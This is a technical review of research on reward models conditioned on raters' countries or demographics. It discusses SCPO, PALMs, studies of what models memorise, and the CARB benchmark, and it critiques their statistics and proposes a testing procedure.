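V_between measures how much countries really differ, and V_error measures the uncertainty of this country's estimate. Suppose 50% of people worldwide pick the shorter response, but 60% of a sample from one country do, with a standard error of 3.5 points. If countries typically differ from the average by 3 points, the country's own data gets a weight of 9 / (9 + 12.25) = 0.42, and the best estimate is about 54%. In Raj's data, fitting a separate line for each rater reduced the prediction error by 7.0%, and pulling those lines towards the average in this way increased the reduction to 8.6%.

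### How SCPO selects and weights pairs

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to fine-tune reward models on PRISM for single countries. They tested their method, SCPO, on Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom because they treated those countries as representing majority opinion. In each country tested, 85% of the raters supplied training data and the other 15% supplied test data.

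SCPO uses a global reward model to decide which pairs to learn from. First, it drops a pair if the global model gave the rater's choice a probability above a threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, every pair on which the global model agrees with the rater disappears, and 41% of the data remains for the older of the two models tested. The best-performing threshold, 0.7, also keeps pairs on which the global model agrees only weakly. Each remaining pair then gets the weight

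weight = min(exp((r₊ − r₋) / β), 1)

where r₊ and r₋ are the global model's scores for the response the rater preferred and the one they rejected. The setting β, which is 1 by default, controls how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows.

In one of the paper's examples, a participant in Canada asked whether Nietzsche was wrong. They gave 92 points to a response saying that an AI could not judge this, and 52 to one saying that his writings had been much debated. The global model scored these responses −0.89 and 0.51, so

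probability of the rater's choice = σ(−0.89 − 0.51) = 0.20

weight = min(exp(−1.40), 1) = 0.25

The pair stays in the training data but counts a quarter as much as a normal pair. In another example, a participant in South Africa preferred one of two poems about family, and the global model slightly preferred the other, scoring it 1.46 against 1.18 for the participant's choice, so that pair has a weight of exp(−0.28) = 0.76.

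In ordinary training, a vote pushes the two scores apart with a force of 1 minus the probability the model gave it, so the votes the model rated least likely have the most effect. Since SCPO starts from the global model, the force would be 0.80 for the Nietzsche pair and 0.57 for the poems without weighting. Weighting changes these to 0.20 and 0.43, which reverses their order. Under SCPO, the votes with the most effect are those to which the global model gave a probability close to one half.

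Oh and colleagues reason that a small disagreement probably reflects a subtle cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view. But a large disagreement is also exactly what a strong national preference would look like. Suppose 80% of people in a country prefer a religious response to a secular one, and the global model gives the religious response a probability of only 10%. Votes for it then have a weight of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11, and votes against it have a weight of 1. With weighting but no filter, training pulls the model towards

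(0.8 × 0.11) / (0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.31

so it would still favour the secular response. The default filter has the opposite effect. It removes all the votes for the secular response, because the global model agrees with them, and the remaining votes pull the model towards 100%. Neither version aims at the true figure of 80%.

### The results

Oh and colleagues fine-tuned two global reward models. One is a small, older model from OpenAssistant, and the other is Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven countries on all the held-out raters' pairs:

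| Method | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, no fine-tuning | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Fine-tuning on all the country's pairs | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Filter and weights, default settings | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Filter and weights, tuned settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

The filter alone did worse than guessing. A model trained only on examples that the global model got wrong can reduce its training loss by reversing the global model's judgements. Reversing all of Tülu 3's judgements would score about 37%, close to the 39% in the table.

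Ordinary fine-tuning raised the OpenAssistant model's accuracy by 3.6 points, and tuned SCPO added another 1.3. SCPO's filter also did better than random selection, with an accuracy of 63.7% compared with 60.3% for the same number of pairs chosen at random and weighted in the same way.

For Tülu 3, the best version of SCPO was only 0.1 points better than ordinary fine-tuning and 0.5 points better than no fine-tuning.

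The paper also describes SCPO as up to 280% more data-efficient, because it drops about half to two thirds of the pairs before training. This saves computing time but not the cost of raters, since someone has to judge each pair before that judgement can be compared with the global model's prediction.

### Ten raters in Mexico

The paper's largest improvement over ordinary fine-tuning was for Mexico, where with the default settings SCPO raised the OpenAssistant model's accuracy from 60.9% to 67.7%.

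Mexico also has the smallest test set. The accuracies reported for single training runs are all multiples of 1/122, so the test set must contain 122 pairs. Many of the main results average three runs on these same pairs, which is why they look like multiples of 1/366. The global model got 63 of the 122 pairs right. If the pairs were independent, an accuracy measured on them would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

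Preference pairs from the same rater are not independent, which reduces the effective size of a test set. PRISM includes 67 residents of Mexico, so a 15% test set has about ten people. With a within-rater correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 58 and the margin of error on accuracy is 13 percentage points. This understates the error, because four rated responses can produce six pairs that share responses.

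Testing two models on the same pairs allows a more precise comparison than this, since a difficult pair is difficult for both. But the 7-point improvement is only about eight pairs. If the models disagreed on 30 pairs, with SCPO right on 19 and ordinary fine-tuning right on 11, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. With the tuned settings, SCPO's lead in Mexico shrinks to three pairs.

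In the six countries other than Mexico, SCPO with default settings averages 61.9%, below the 62.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Tuned SCPO still leads ordinary fine-tuning there by 1.1 points. By the same arithmetic, the seven test sets together contain 2,265 pairs from roughly 70 raters. Tuned SCPO got about 23 more of these pairs right than ordinary fine-tuning did.

The tuning is another reason for doubt. The researchers tried a range of values on the PRISM evaluation, and the settings they chose, a threshold of 0.7 and a β of 1.1, had the highest average accuracy. The paper describes separate training and test raters but no third group for choosing settings. If the researchers chose the settings by their test scores, those scores are somewhat too high.

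Repeating the experiment also seems to change the results by more than the method improves them. The main results give 62.7% for the default settings, while the trial of different thresholds gives 61.0% for what appear to be the same settings. This 1.7-point gap is larger than tuned SCPO's 1.3-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

### Would another country's data have worked as well?

Preference pairs from any country would teach a reward model to handle PRISM's short and sometimes truncated responses, so a better score after fine-tuning on Chilean data doesn't show that the model learned anything about Chile.

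The missing comparison is easy to describe. A researcher would fine-tune one copy of the global model on Chilean pairs and another on the same number of pairs from New Zealand, then test both on held-out Chileans. If the two copies did equally well, the improvement would come from what the raters in both countries have in common. Oh and colleagues report no such test. (The next section covers controls of this kind.)

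The evidence suggests that much of the improvement would remain after the swap. Tülu 3 scored 62.6% without any country's data, slightly more than the OpenAssistant model achieved after fine-tuning on each country's own pairs. A better general model therefore improved accuracy at least as much as the country data did. Raj's reward model was trained on PRISM participants from all countries, without information about their countries, and predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 held-out raters. That figure isn't directly comparable, because Raj used a different model and included American and British raters, but it shows how accurate a model trained on pooled data can be.

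### A subset made of the global model's errors

Oh and colleagues also report accuracy on a "true country-specific" subset, which contains the test pairs where the global model's prediction differed from the rater's choice. The global model scores 0% on this subset by definition. For the OpenAssistant model, the subset includes 41% of all test pairs and 59 of Mexico's 122.

A rater may disagree with the global model because of a national preference, a personal preference or a careless click, or because the global model is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a participant in Canada asked whether they were too old to learn Japanese. One response answered the question. The other began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if the chatbot were continuing the user's message. The participant preferred the answer, but the global model strongly preferred the other response.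 The definition above would count the participant's preference as distinctively Canadian, even though wanting an answer to one's question is not specific to Canada.

The subset of preferences that counts as "country-specific" also depends on the global model. Tülu 3 makes fewer errors than the OpenAssistant model, so the subset is smaller for the same countries, even though the raters' preferences did not change.

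The researchers acknowledge that the subset is a convenient measurement tool and does not capture authentic cultural values, which would require ethnographic work. They use it mainly as a warning sign, because a model that does very well on the subset and badly overall has probably learned to contradict the global model. The filter-only version, which scored 63% on the subset, learned to do this.

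On the subset, ordinary fine-tuning of the OpenAssistant model corrected about 27% of the global model's errors but introduced errors in roughly 13% of the judgements that had been right. For tuned SCPO, the figures are about 29% and 12%.

### A check against opinion surveys

In a second test, Oh and colleagues ran the OpenAssistant models on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, and compared the models' scores for the possible answers with how people in each country had answered. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, SCPO averaged 0.90 and the global model 0.83. SCPO matched people's answers better than the global model did in Chile, Mexico and Canada, but slightly worse in Australia.

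These results don't show that SCPO is better than ordinary fine-tuning, because the comparison leaves ordinary fine-tuning out. It also includes only countries where a version of SCPO had already won on PRISM.

Another weakness of the measure is that it can improve even when the model has learned nothing new about anyone's opinions. To compare scores with a survey, researchers have to convert them into shares of respondents, usually with a formula that exaggerates large differences between scores. Suppose 50%, 30% and 20% of people chose three answers, and a model scores those answers 2, 1 and 0. The usual formula gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. If fine-tuning only halved the scores, the shares would be 51%, 31% and 19%, which nearly match the survey. Halving the scores would not change accuracy on preference pairs, which depends only on which score is higher.

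### PALMs

*PALMs* trains five models, one for each country in Community Alignment, to predict which of two responses a rater will choose. Each starts from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and receives a prompt, the two responses, and the rater's ethnicity, age, gender, education and political leaning. The models output text instead of a score, so they are not reward models in the strict sense.

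For every pair in the training data, the researchers had another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, write explanations of why the rater might have picked one response and rejected the other. The explanations drew on five theories from psychology and the social sciences, covering personality, national culture, personal values, beliefs about the world and moral intuitions. The Llama models were given these explanations during training but were not penalised for failing to reproduce them. Before making a prediction, they write their own explanation.

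The main test measured how closely each model's answers matched its country's on a personality questionnaire, questions about cultural norms, and surveys of opinions and moral views. The table gives the average of the four results, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Country | Llama before training | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trained on the country's choices | Trained on choices and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
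| United States | 0.522 | 0.642 | 0.683 | 0.726 |
| India | 0.490 | 0.646 | 0.653 | 0.738 |
| Brazil | 0.468 | 0.592 | 0.588 | 0.618 |
| France | 0.491 | 0.634 | 0.613 | 0.647 |
| Italy | 0.487 | 0.643 | 0.590 | 0.703 |

The full models beat Gemini, a general-purpose Google model given only the description of the person, by an average of 8.6%, though the margins of error overlap in Brazil and France.

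Training on the raters' choices improved every Llama model, but without the explanations, the trained models fell behind Gemini in Brazil, France and Italy. A large part of the final improvement therefore came from text that Qwen wrote after being told what the rater had chosen. If Qwen explained an Indian rater's choice by respect for authority, the model would learn that association whether or not it had anything to do with the rater's reasons. The researchers had two people check a sample of the explanations, but only for how well they applied the theories to the rater's description, and no one could ask the raters about their actual reasons.

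The results on individual choices look more useful for reward modelling. The Indian model correctly predicted 64.2% of choices in PRISM, compared with 59.3% for Gemini, and the Brazilian model predicted 68.7%, compared with 63.5%. But PRISM has no residents of either country, so these figures presumably come from emigrants, and only nine of those were born in India. If choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, those nine people's choices provide as much information as at most 90 independent ones, which gives a margin of error of at least 10 points.

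On another benchmark of personal preferences, the full models reached 66.9%, compared with 62.3% for Llama before training. Models trained with generic explanations, without the five theories, reached only 53.3%. So the style of the explanations can matter more than whether a model has seen a country's data. As with SCPO, it would be useful to swap the countries and test whether the French model predicts Brazilians' choices as well as the Brazilian model does.

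### What translation removes

*PALMs* used Qwen to translate all the French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi data into English before training. This makes the five models easier to compare, because a difference between them can't come from Llama's weaker Hindi. It also prevents a model from recognising a country by its language.

Some preferences are about language, and translating the responses into English can hide them. A French rater may choose a response because it addresses them with the formal *vous* and not the familiar *tu*. Both become "you" in English, so the model can only link the choice to other differences between the responses. Another rater may reject a response because its Hindi is clumsy. If the translation is fluent, the model may learn to score the response's content lower instead.

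The problem affects some countries more than others. American data needed no translation, and roughly half of India's comparisons were already in English, but Qwen translated nearly all the data from Brazil, France and Italy. The researchers acknowledge that their models may miss cultural information in preferences people express in their own languages. SCPO's data needed no translation because PRISM's participants wrote almost entirely in English, but a model trained on Mexicans' English conversations may not predict what they prefer in Spanish.

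### Training on one demographic group at a time

Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained chatbots directly on the judgements of different demographic groups in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026). They recruited 1,095 people, 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany (the other seven did not give a country). Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The prompts came from one shared pool of 1,761 items, so differences between groups can't come from raters choosing different topics, as they can in PRISM.

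Men were less likely than women to find a response toxic, and Black participants were more likely than White participants to find one emotionally aware. The paper describes these differences as 18% and 44%, but the figures are changes in odds rather than probabilities. If half of White participants found a response emotionally aware, 44% higher odds would mean that 59% of Black participants did. If half of women found a response toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did.

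The extended version of the paper (2025) reports the full regressions, in which living in Germany instead of the United States had no statistically significant effect on any of the five ratings, after accounting for gender, age, politics and ethnicity. The effect on helpfulness was closest to significance, with a p-value of 0.07. Germany and the United States are both rich Western countries, so larger differences may exist elsewhere. But a developer with this dataset would have more reason to condition a model on gender or ethnicity than on country.

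Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They repeated this with seven language models and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results:

| Comparison | Quality judged | Difference on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Women's feedback minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' feedback minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
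| White participants' feedback minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The judge gave each response 0 or 1 for emotional awareness, so a difference of 0.049 means about 5 more responses in 100 passed. How the researchers processed the ratings had effects at least as large. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on only the majority's rating, a difference of 0.084.

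Only 138 participants were Black, compared with 748 who were White. Because the ethnic comparison used equal amounts of feedback from the two groups, each group could contribute at most about 690 ratings per quality. The comparison may also mix the effects of ethnicity and country. If most of the Black participants lived in the United States, as seems likely, the White participants' feedback contained many more ratings from Germany.

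GPT-4o-mini scored both models by its own standard of emotional awareness, so the scores don't show that White participants' feedback produces chatbots that everyone would find more emotionally aware. Black participants had found more of the original responses emotionally aware, so they may have understood the term differently, and a model could satisfy them but score poorly with GPT-4o-mini. To find out whether a model trained on a group's feedback suits that group, the researchers would have had to show both models' responses to Black and White participants who had supplied none of the training data.

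## Testing what the reward model learned

A reward model can predict raters' choices in a country fairly well without learning that country's preferences. Raters in one country may have discussed different subjects, seen different chatbots or joined at a different time from raters elsewhere, and a model can use any of these differences to lower its training loss. Its accuracy then falls when those circumstances change.

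| What the model may learn | How it can look like a national preference | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | A country's raters mostly chose the longer of two responses | When all responses are about equally long |
| Which chatbot wrote the response | One chatbot's style was popular with a country's raters | When newer chatbots replace it |
| Topic | People in one country asked more about politics | When people elsewhere ask the same questions |
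| Individual raters' habits | A few people supplied most of the country's pairs | When other people from that country rate responses |
| How raters were recruited | One group joined later or through another channel | When raters come from somewhere else |

### Measuring what models memorise

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* investigates which of these a reward model relies on. The researchers trained 25 copies of a small reward model on PRISM, each on a different selection of raters, and did the same with part of Community Alignment. Every rater's choices were in 20 of the training sets and missing from the other five. For each preference pair, they then calculated

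memorisation = average probability of the rater's choice when trained on the pair − average probability when not

Suppose the models gave a choice a probability of 0.90 after training on it and 0.55 without training on it. The difference of 0.35 would mean that they mostly had to memorise the choice. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.90, a general rule learned from other raters would have been nearly enough to predict it. Because the researchers left out whole raters rather than single pairs, the difference also includes anything the models learned about a person from their other choices.

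The researchers next trained a small neural network to predict these results from the features of each pair, such as the difference in length or the rater's education. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. The table gives the average size of the contribution from each group of features. The numbers have no natural unit, but larger ones mean the features mattered more.

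| Features | PRISM: predicting unseen raters | PRISM: memorisation | Community Alignment: predicting unseen raters | Community Alignment: memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot wrote each response | 0.44 | 0.45 | Only one chatbot | Only one chatbot |
| How strongly raters preferred the response | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusals and similar behaviour | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
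| The rater's profile | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

In PRISM, the most important feature was which chatbot had written each response. The reward models never saw the chatbots' names, but they could recognise the chatbots' styles and ranked the 21 chatbots much as the raters did. When a rater chose a response from an unpopular chatbot, the models usually predicted the wrong choice unless they had trained on that rater's data. Favouring popular chatbots is a useful rule within PRISM because some of the chatbots really were better. But a country-conditioned model could similarly learn that South Africans like mistral-7b's style, which would be of little use with the chatbots of 2026.

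The models also learned raters' general preference for longer responses and dislike of refusals, but could fit the exceptions only by memorising them. They predicted poorly when an unseen rater preferred a response in a language other than English, and this weakness could affect some countries much more than others.

The rater's profile mattered much less in PRISM. Western Asia, where all 61 participants lived in Israel, had the largest effect of any region on predictions for unseen raters, which were somewhat worse there. That effect was about a third as large as the effect of a response partly complying with the request when the alternative did not.

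### Less educated raters or a second wave?

In Community Alignment, the rater's profile ranked second for memorisation and first for predicting unseen raters. This was mainly because the models did badly on unseen raters with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these raters had joined in the second wave of recruitment, which targeted under-represented groups. The researchers found no difference in these raters' English or topics, and concluded that the models had memorised an artefact of how the dataset was made.

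That is possible, but the data can't separate the effect of recruitment from the effect of education. People with less schooling may want different responses, and a model trained mostly on graduates would then predict their choices badly regardless of when they joined. Less educated raters from the first wave would be the natural comparison, but they make up only about 2% of raters, or roughly 15 people.

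Predicted memorisation differed by only 0.02 between people living in India and people living in the United States. Living in India lowered it by 0.19 and living in the United States lowered it by 0.17, but everyone in this part of the dataset lived in one of the two countries, so the relevant figure is the difference between them. The ethnicity field may capture some of the effect of country, because its main categories are different in each country.

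### How far the memorisation results go

The reward models had 1 billion parameters, far fewer than most models in use. A smaller experiment on PRISM with 3 billion parameters gave very similar results, but this is weak evidence about models many times larger. The researchers trained for three passes through the data to study memorisation, although accuracy was best after one (65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, compared with 63% and 69% after three). A developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorisation.

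The effect of preference strength in PRISM is partly due to the training method, which trained the reward model to give two responses scores that were further apart when the rater's slider positions were further apart. For Community Alignment, the researchers used only the English data, from about 770 raters, and had to estimate preference strength from prompts that several people had answered.

All the results are associations, and the features explained only 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment. The reward models weren't given the rater's country, so the experiment doesn't show what a model with that information would memorise.

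### Finding features without choosing them in advance

A researcher who tests a list of features can miss one that nobody thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to find features in the data itself. The method converts both responses in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and trains a sparse autoencoder (a type of neural network) to reconstruct each difference from a small number of learned features. A language model then reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what they have in common.

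*What do Reward Models Memorize?* applies a version of this method to both datasets, using 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. In PRISM, the pairs that models predicted well with or without training on them tended to have long, neutral responses that did what the user asked. The pairs that models had to memorise often had a very short preferred response, sometimes a single word. Pairs with responses on controversial political subjects fell in between.

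In Community Alignment, the six features whose descriptions best matched the data all concerned whether a response used lists or continuous prose. This is disappointing because the dataset's creators deliberately varied the values in the responses. A reward model could easily learn a country's formatting preferences before learning anything about its values. One feature did relate to values, describing responses that interpreted a subject in spiritual terms, but it was active in only about 2% of pairs.

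These descriptions are tentative. The researchers struggled to reproduce the features that *What's In My Human Feedback?* reports, and many of the features they found were nearly identical. To get more distinct features, they had to train the autoencoder to separate memorised pairs from the others as well. They also represented the responses with a small language model, which may have captured layout more easily than values.

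### Does a profile help once the rater is known?

A country label can improve predictions by narrowing down who the rater is. PRISM has only one resident of Iceland, so the label "Iceland" identifies that person. A model tested on new choices by the same people it was trained on may therefore appear to have learned what Icelanders prefer when it has learned only what that one person prefers.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested for this effect using five datasets, including DICES-350, in which people rated single texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness or safety. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings and varied what it knew about the rater:

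| Information besides the text | New texts, same raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and education | Better than the text alone | About the same as the text alone |
| ID number | Much better than the text alone | About the same, as expected |
| Both | About the same as the ID number | About the same as the text alone |

The profile didn't help with new raters, as it should have if the model had learned how age or race affects ratings. To find out why, the researchers compared raters whose combination of traits was unique with raters who had a common combination. The profile helped mainly with the unique raters and brought no consistent improvement for the others. The model had apparently used the profile to identify individual raters.

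Orlikowski and colleagues cite a contrary result from a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in which demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings, while ID numbers gave worse results than the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that future work examine whether differences between datasets and model designs explain the conflict. The analysis of cultural zones in eight safety datasets also found that knowing where raters come from slightly improves predictions of their ratings, even after accounting for age and gender.

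*Beyond Demographics* can't settle the question for nationality, because all of its raters were in the United States. They also judged single texts instead of choosing between two responses. But the paper does show that testing a model on raters from its training data can make demographic information look useful even when it doesn't improve predictions for new raters.

### A rater's past choices

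If a person's profile reveals little about their preferences, their earlier choices may reveal more. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) compared profiles with earlier choices on PRISM. A language model guesses why someone made their earlier choices and keeps the explanations that led to correct predictions. It then writes a short description of the person and selects a few of their choices as examples. The same model, acting as a judge, uses the description and examples to predict the person's next choice.

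The researchers tested the method on 378 PRISM participants. They kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly, so the test is harder than usual. The table gives accuracy for three sizes of Llama model, in billions of parameters:

| Method | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the rater | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Judge given the rater's demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
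| Judge using SynthesizeMe (best version) | 52.2% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Reward model trained on PRISM, no information about the rater | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| The same kind of reward model, with descriptions of raters | 61.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |

The margins of error are about 1.3 points for the judges and 1.7 for the reward models. Ryan and colleagues conclude that past choices are more useful than demographics, and past choices did better by 3.9 points with the largest model. With the smallest model, however, demographics did better than SynthesizeMe and improved on the uninformed judge by 3.3 points, which is more than chance would easily explain. The demographics were only included in the judge's prompt, so a model trained to use them might do better still.

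The ordinary reward model, which received no information about the rater, beat every judge by at least 5 points. Adding descriptions of raters to it made no clear difference. The comparison with the judges favours the reward models, because they were trained on much more data, including the test participants' earlier conversations. Even so, an untrained judge is too weak a baseline for a personalised or country-conditioned model, which needs to beat an ordinary reward model trained on the same dataset.

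Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, build personal preferences into the reward model. Their model gives each response several basic scores, and each rater has a set of weights that add up to 1:

r(response, rater) = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

Suppose the first score measures brevity and the second measures detail. Response A scores 2 and 0, and response B scores 0 and 1. For a rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A totals 1.6 and B totals 0.2, so A wins. For a rater with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A totals 0.4 and B totals 0.8, so B wins. In practice, the model learns the basic scores from everyone's choices, and these scores may not have such clear meanings. To add a new rater, a developer only has to estimate that person's weights, which takes a few of their choices.

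Bose and colleagues report better predictions for new users than earlier methods achieved on several datasets, including PRISM. The model learns its basic scores without these users' choices, but it still needs a few choices from each user to estimate that person's weights. It therefore can't directly predict the preferences of someone known only to live in Chile. A researcher could still use the weights to study countries. If Chileans' weights have the same average as everyone else's and vary as much, knowing that a rater is Chilean doesn't help predict their preferences.

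### A test procedure

The following checks can separate national preferences from the alternatives, whether a single model receives a country label or each country has its own model.

| Check | What to do | Result if the model learned national preferences | Result if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out raters | Divide each country's raters into groups for training, choosing settings and testing | It beats a global model trained on the same dataset | Its advantage is limited to raters it trained on |
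| Simple baselines | Always pick the longer response, or the one from the chatbot that won more often in training | It clearly beats both | It may do little better than one of them |
| Shuffled country labels | Reassign countries at random among the raters and train again | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Wrong country | Train on equally many raters and pairs from another country | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays about the same |
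| Intervals resampled by rater | Recalculate the advantage on many random draws of test raters | The interval excludes zero if there are enough raters | The interval usually includes zero |
| A new sample | Recruit people in the country through another channel and show them responses from current chatbots | The advantage remains | The advantage disappears |

When shuffling the labels, a researcher has to keep each person's choices together. Otherwise the shuffling would break the link between a label and particular raters, and that alone could lower accuracy.

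The wrong-country test can also mislead if raters wrote their own prompts. A model trained on Chileans' ratings was trained on more questions about Chile, so it may predict Chileans' choices better than a model trained on New Zealanders' ratings even if it has learned nothing about Chilean tastes. Using prompts and responses that raters in both countries judged avoids this problem. A single model that takes a country label can be tested more simply, by switching the label from Chile to New Zealand while keeping the prompt and responses the same. If the predictions for Chilean raters don't get worse, the model isn't making good use of the label.

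### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer tests a model for country X on 60 held-out raters, each of whom made 20 choices on shared prompts. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Method | Accuracy in country X |
|---|---|
| Always pick the longer response | 57% |
| Global model before fine-tuning | 62% |
| Fine-tuned on raters with shuffled country labels | 65% |
| Fine-tuned on raters from country Y | 65% |
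| Fine-tuned on raters from country X | 67% |

Fine-tuning on data from country X improved accuracy by 5 points, but fine-tuning on data from any other country would have improved it by 3. Those 3 points probably come from learning about the dataset's prompts and responses, so only the remaining 2 could reflect preferences specific to country X.

The next step is to check whether the 2-point difference could be due to chance. Suppose the X and Y models disagree on 120 of the 1,200 pairs, with the X model right on 72 and the Y model on 48. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the X model's advantage would be about 0.2 to 3.8 points, which excludes zero.

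But choices by the same person are related, so the developer draws 60 raters at random from the 60 in the test set, allowing repeats, and includes all the choices of each rater drawn. The developer then recalculates the advantage and repeats the process several thousand times. If the advantage varies between raters with a standard deviation of 12 points, the middle 95% of the results will run from about −1 to 5. This range includes zero, so the test hasn't shown that data from country X is better than data from country Y.

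For an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 2 points, the developer would need

(2.8 × 12 / 2)² ≈ 280 test raters

In PRISM, only the United States and the United Kingdom have at least 280 raters. Community Alignment has 505 French raters, but setting aside 280 of them would leave only 225 for training. The developer could instead divide the 505 into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until every group has been the test group. All 505 would then count as held-out raters.

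Suppose this larger test confirms the 2-point advantage. The developer then randomly selects 280 new people from country X's population register to rate responses from newer chatbots, and the advantage falls to zero, with an interval of −1.4 to 1.4 points. The model has learned something real about the people who rate chatbots on the original platform, but what it learned doesn't apply when the country's wider population rates newer chatbots. Having the new raters judge the old responses would show which change was responsible.

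### CARB as an outside test

A benchmark made from other sources can test whether a reward model recognises culturally appropriate responses outside its own dataset. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB for this purpose. Its team is different from the one that created Community Alignment. CARB contains 8,576 questions covering ten cultures, each represented by one language: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. The questions concern everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language, including idioms.

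For each question, the reward model has to score the correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Language models wrote all the responses. The researchers gave them reference material about the right culture for the correct response and deliberately mismatched material for the wrong ones. Three people checked 200 questions per culture and agreed more than 80% of the time.

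Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose language model used as a judge, had the highest average of the models tested, at 76.5%. The best conventional reward model, which outputs only a score, reached 73.0%. Models did well on safety and worst on values, where their results also varied most between cultures.

A reward model's CARB score helps predict how well chatbots trained with it will do on other cultural benchmarks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used 17 reward models to train chatbots and then tested the chatbots on three such benchmarks. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the chatbots' results, while their scores on a translated general-purpose benchmark explained less than 10%.

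The researchers also tested what the scores depend on, using 100 questions each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They changed the central cultural fact in a response, which should change its score a lot. They also removed the name of the culture, translated the response or rephrased it, which should matter much less. The best models' scores followed this pattern, but the weaker models' scores changed more in response to the superficial edits. A developer could run the same test on a country-conditioned model, for example by changing the advice in a response while keeping its length and layout.

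A high score on CARB doesn't show that a reward model can predict a country's preferences. A model can recognize a Korean custom without being able to predict whether Koreans prefer short answers, and a question about values with a single correct response can't reflect disagreement within a culture. Languages also don't correspond to countries, so a Chilean and a Mexican reward model would be tested on the same Spanish questions with the same correct answers.
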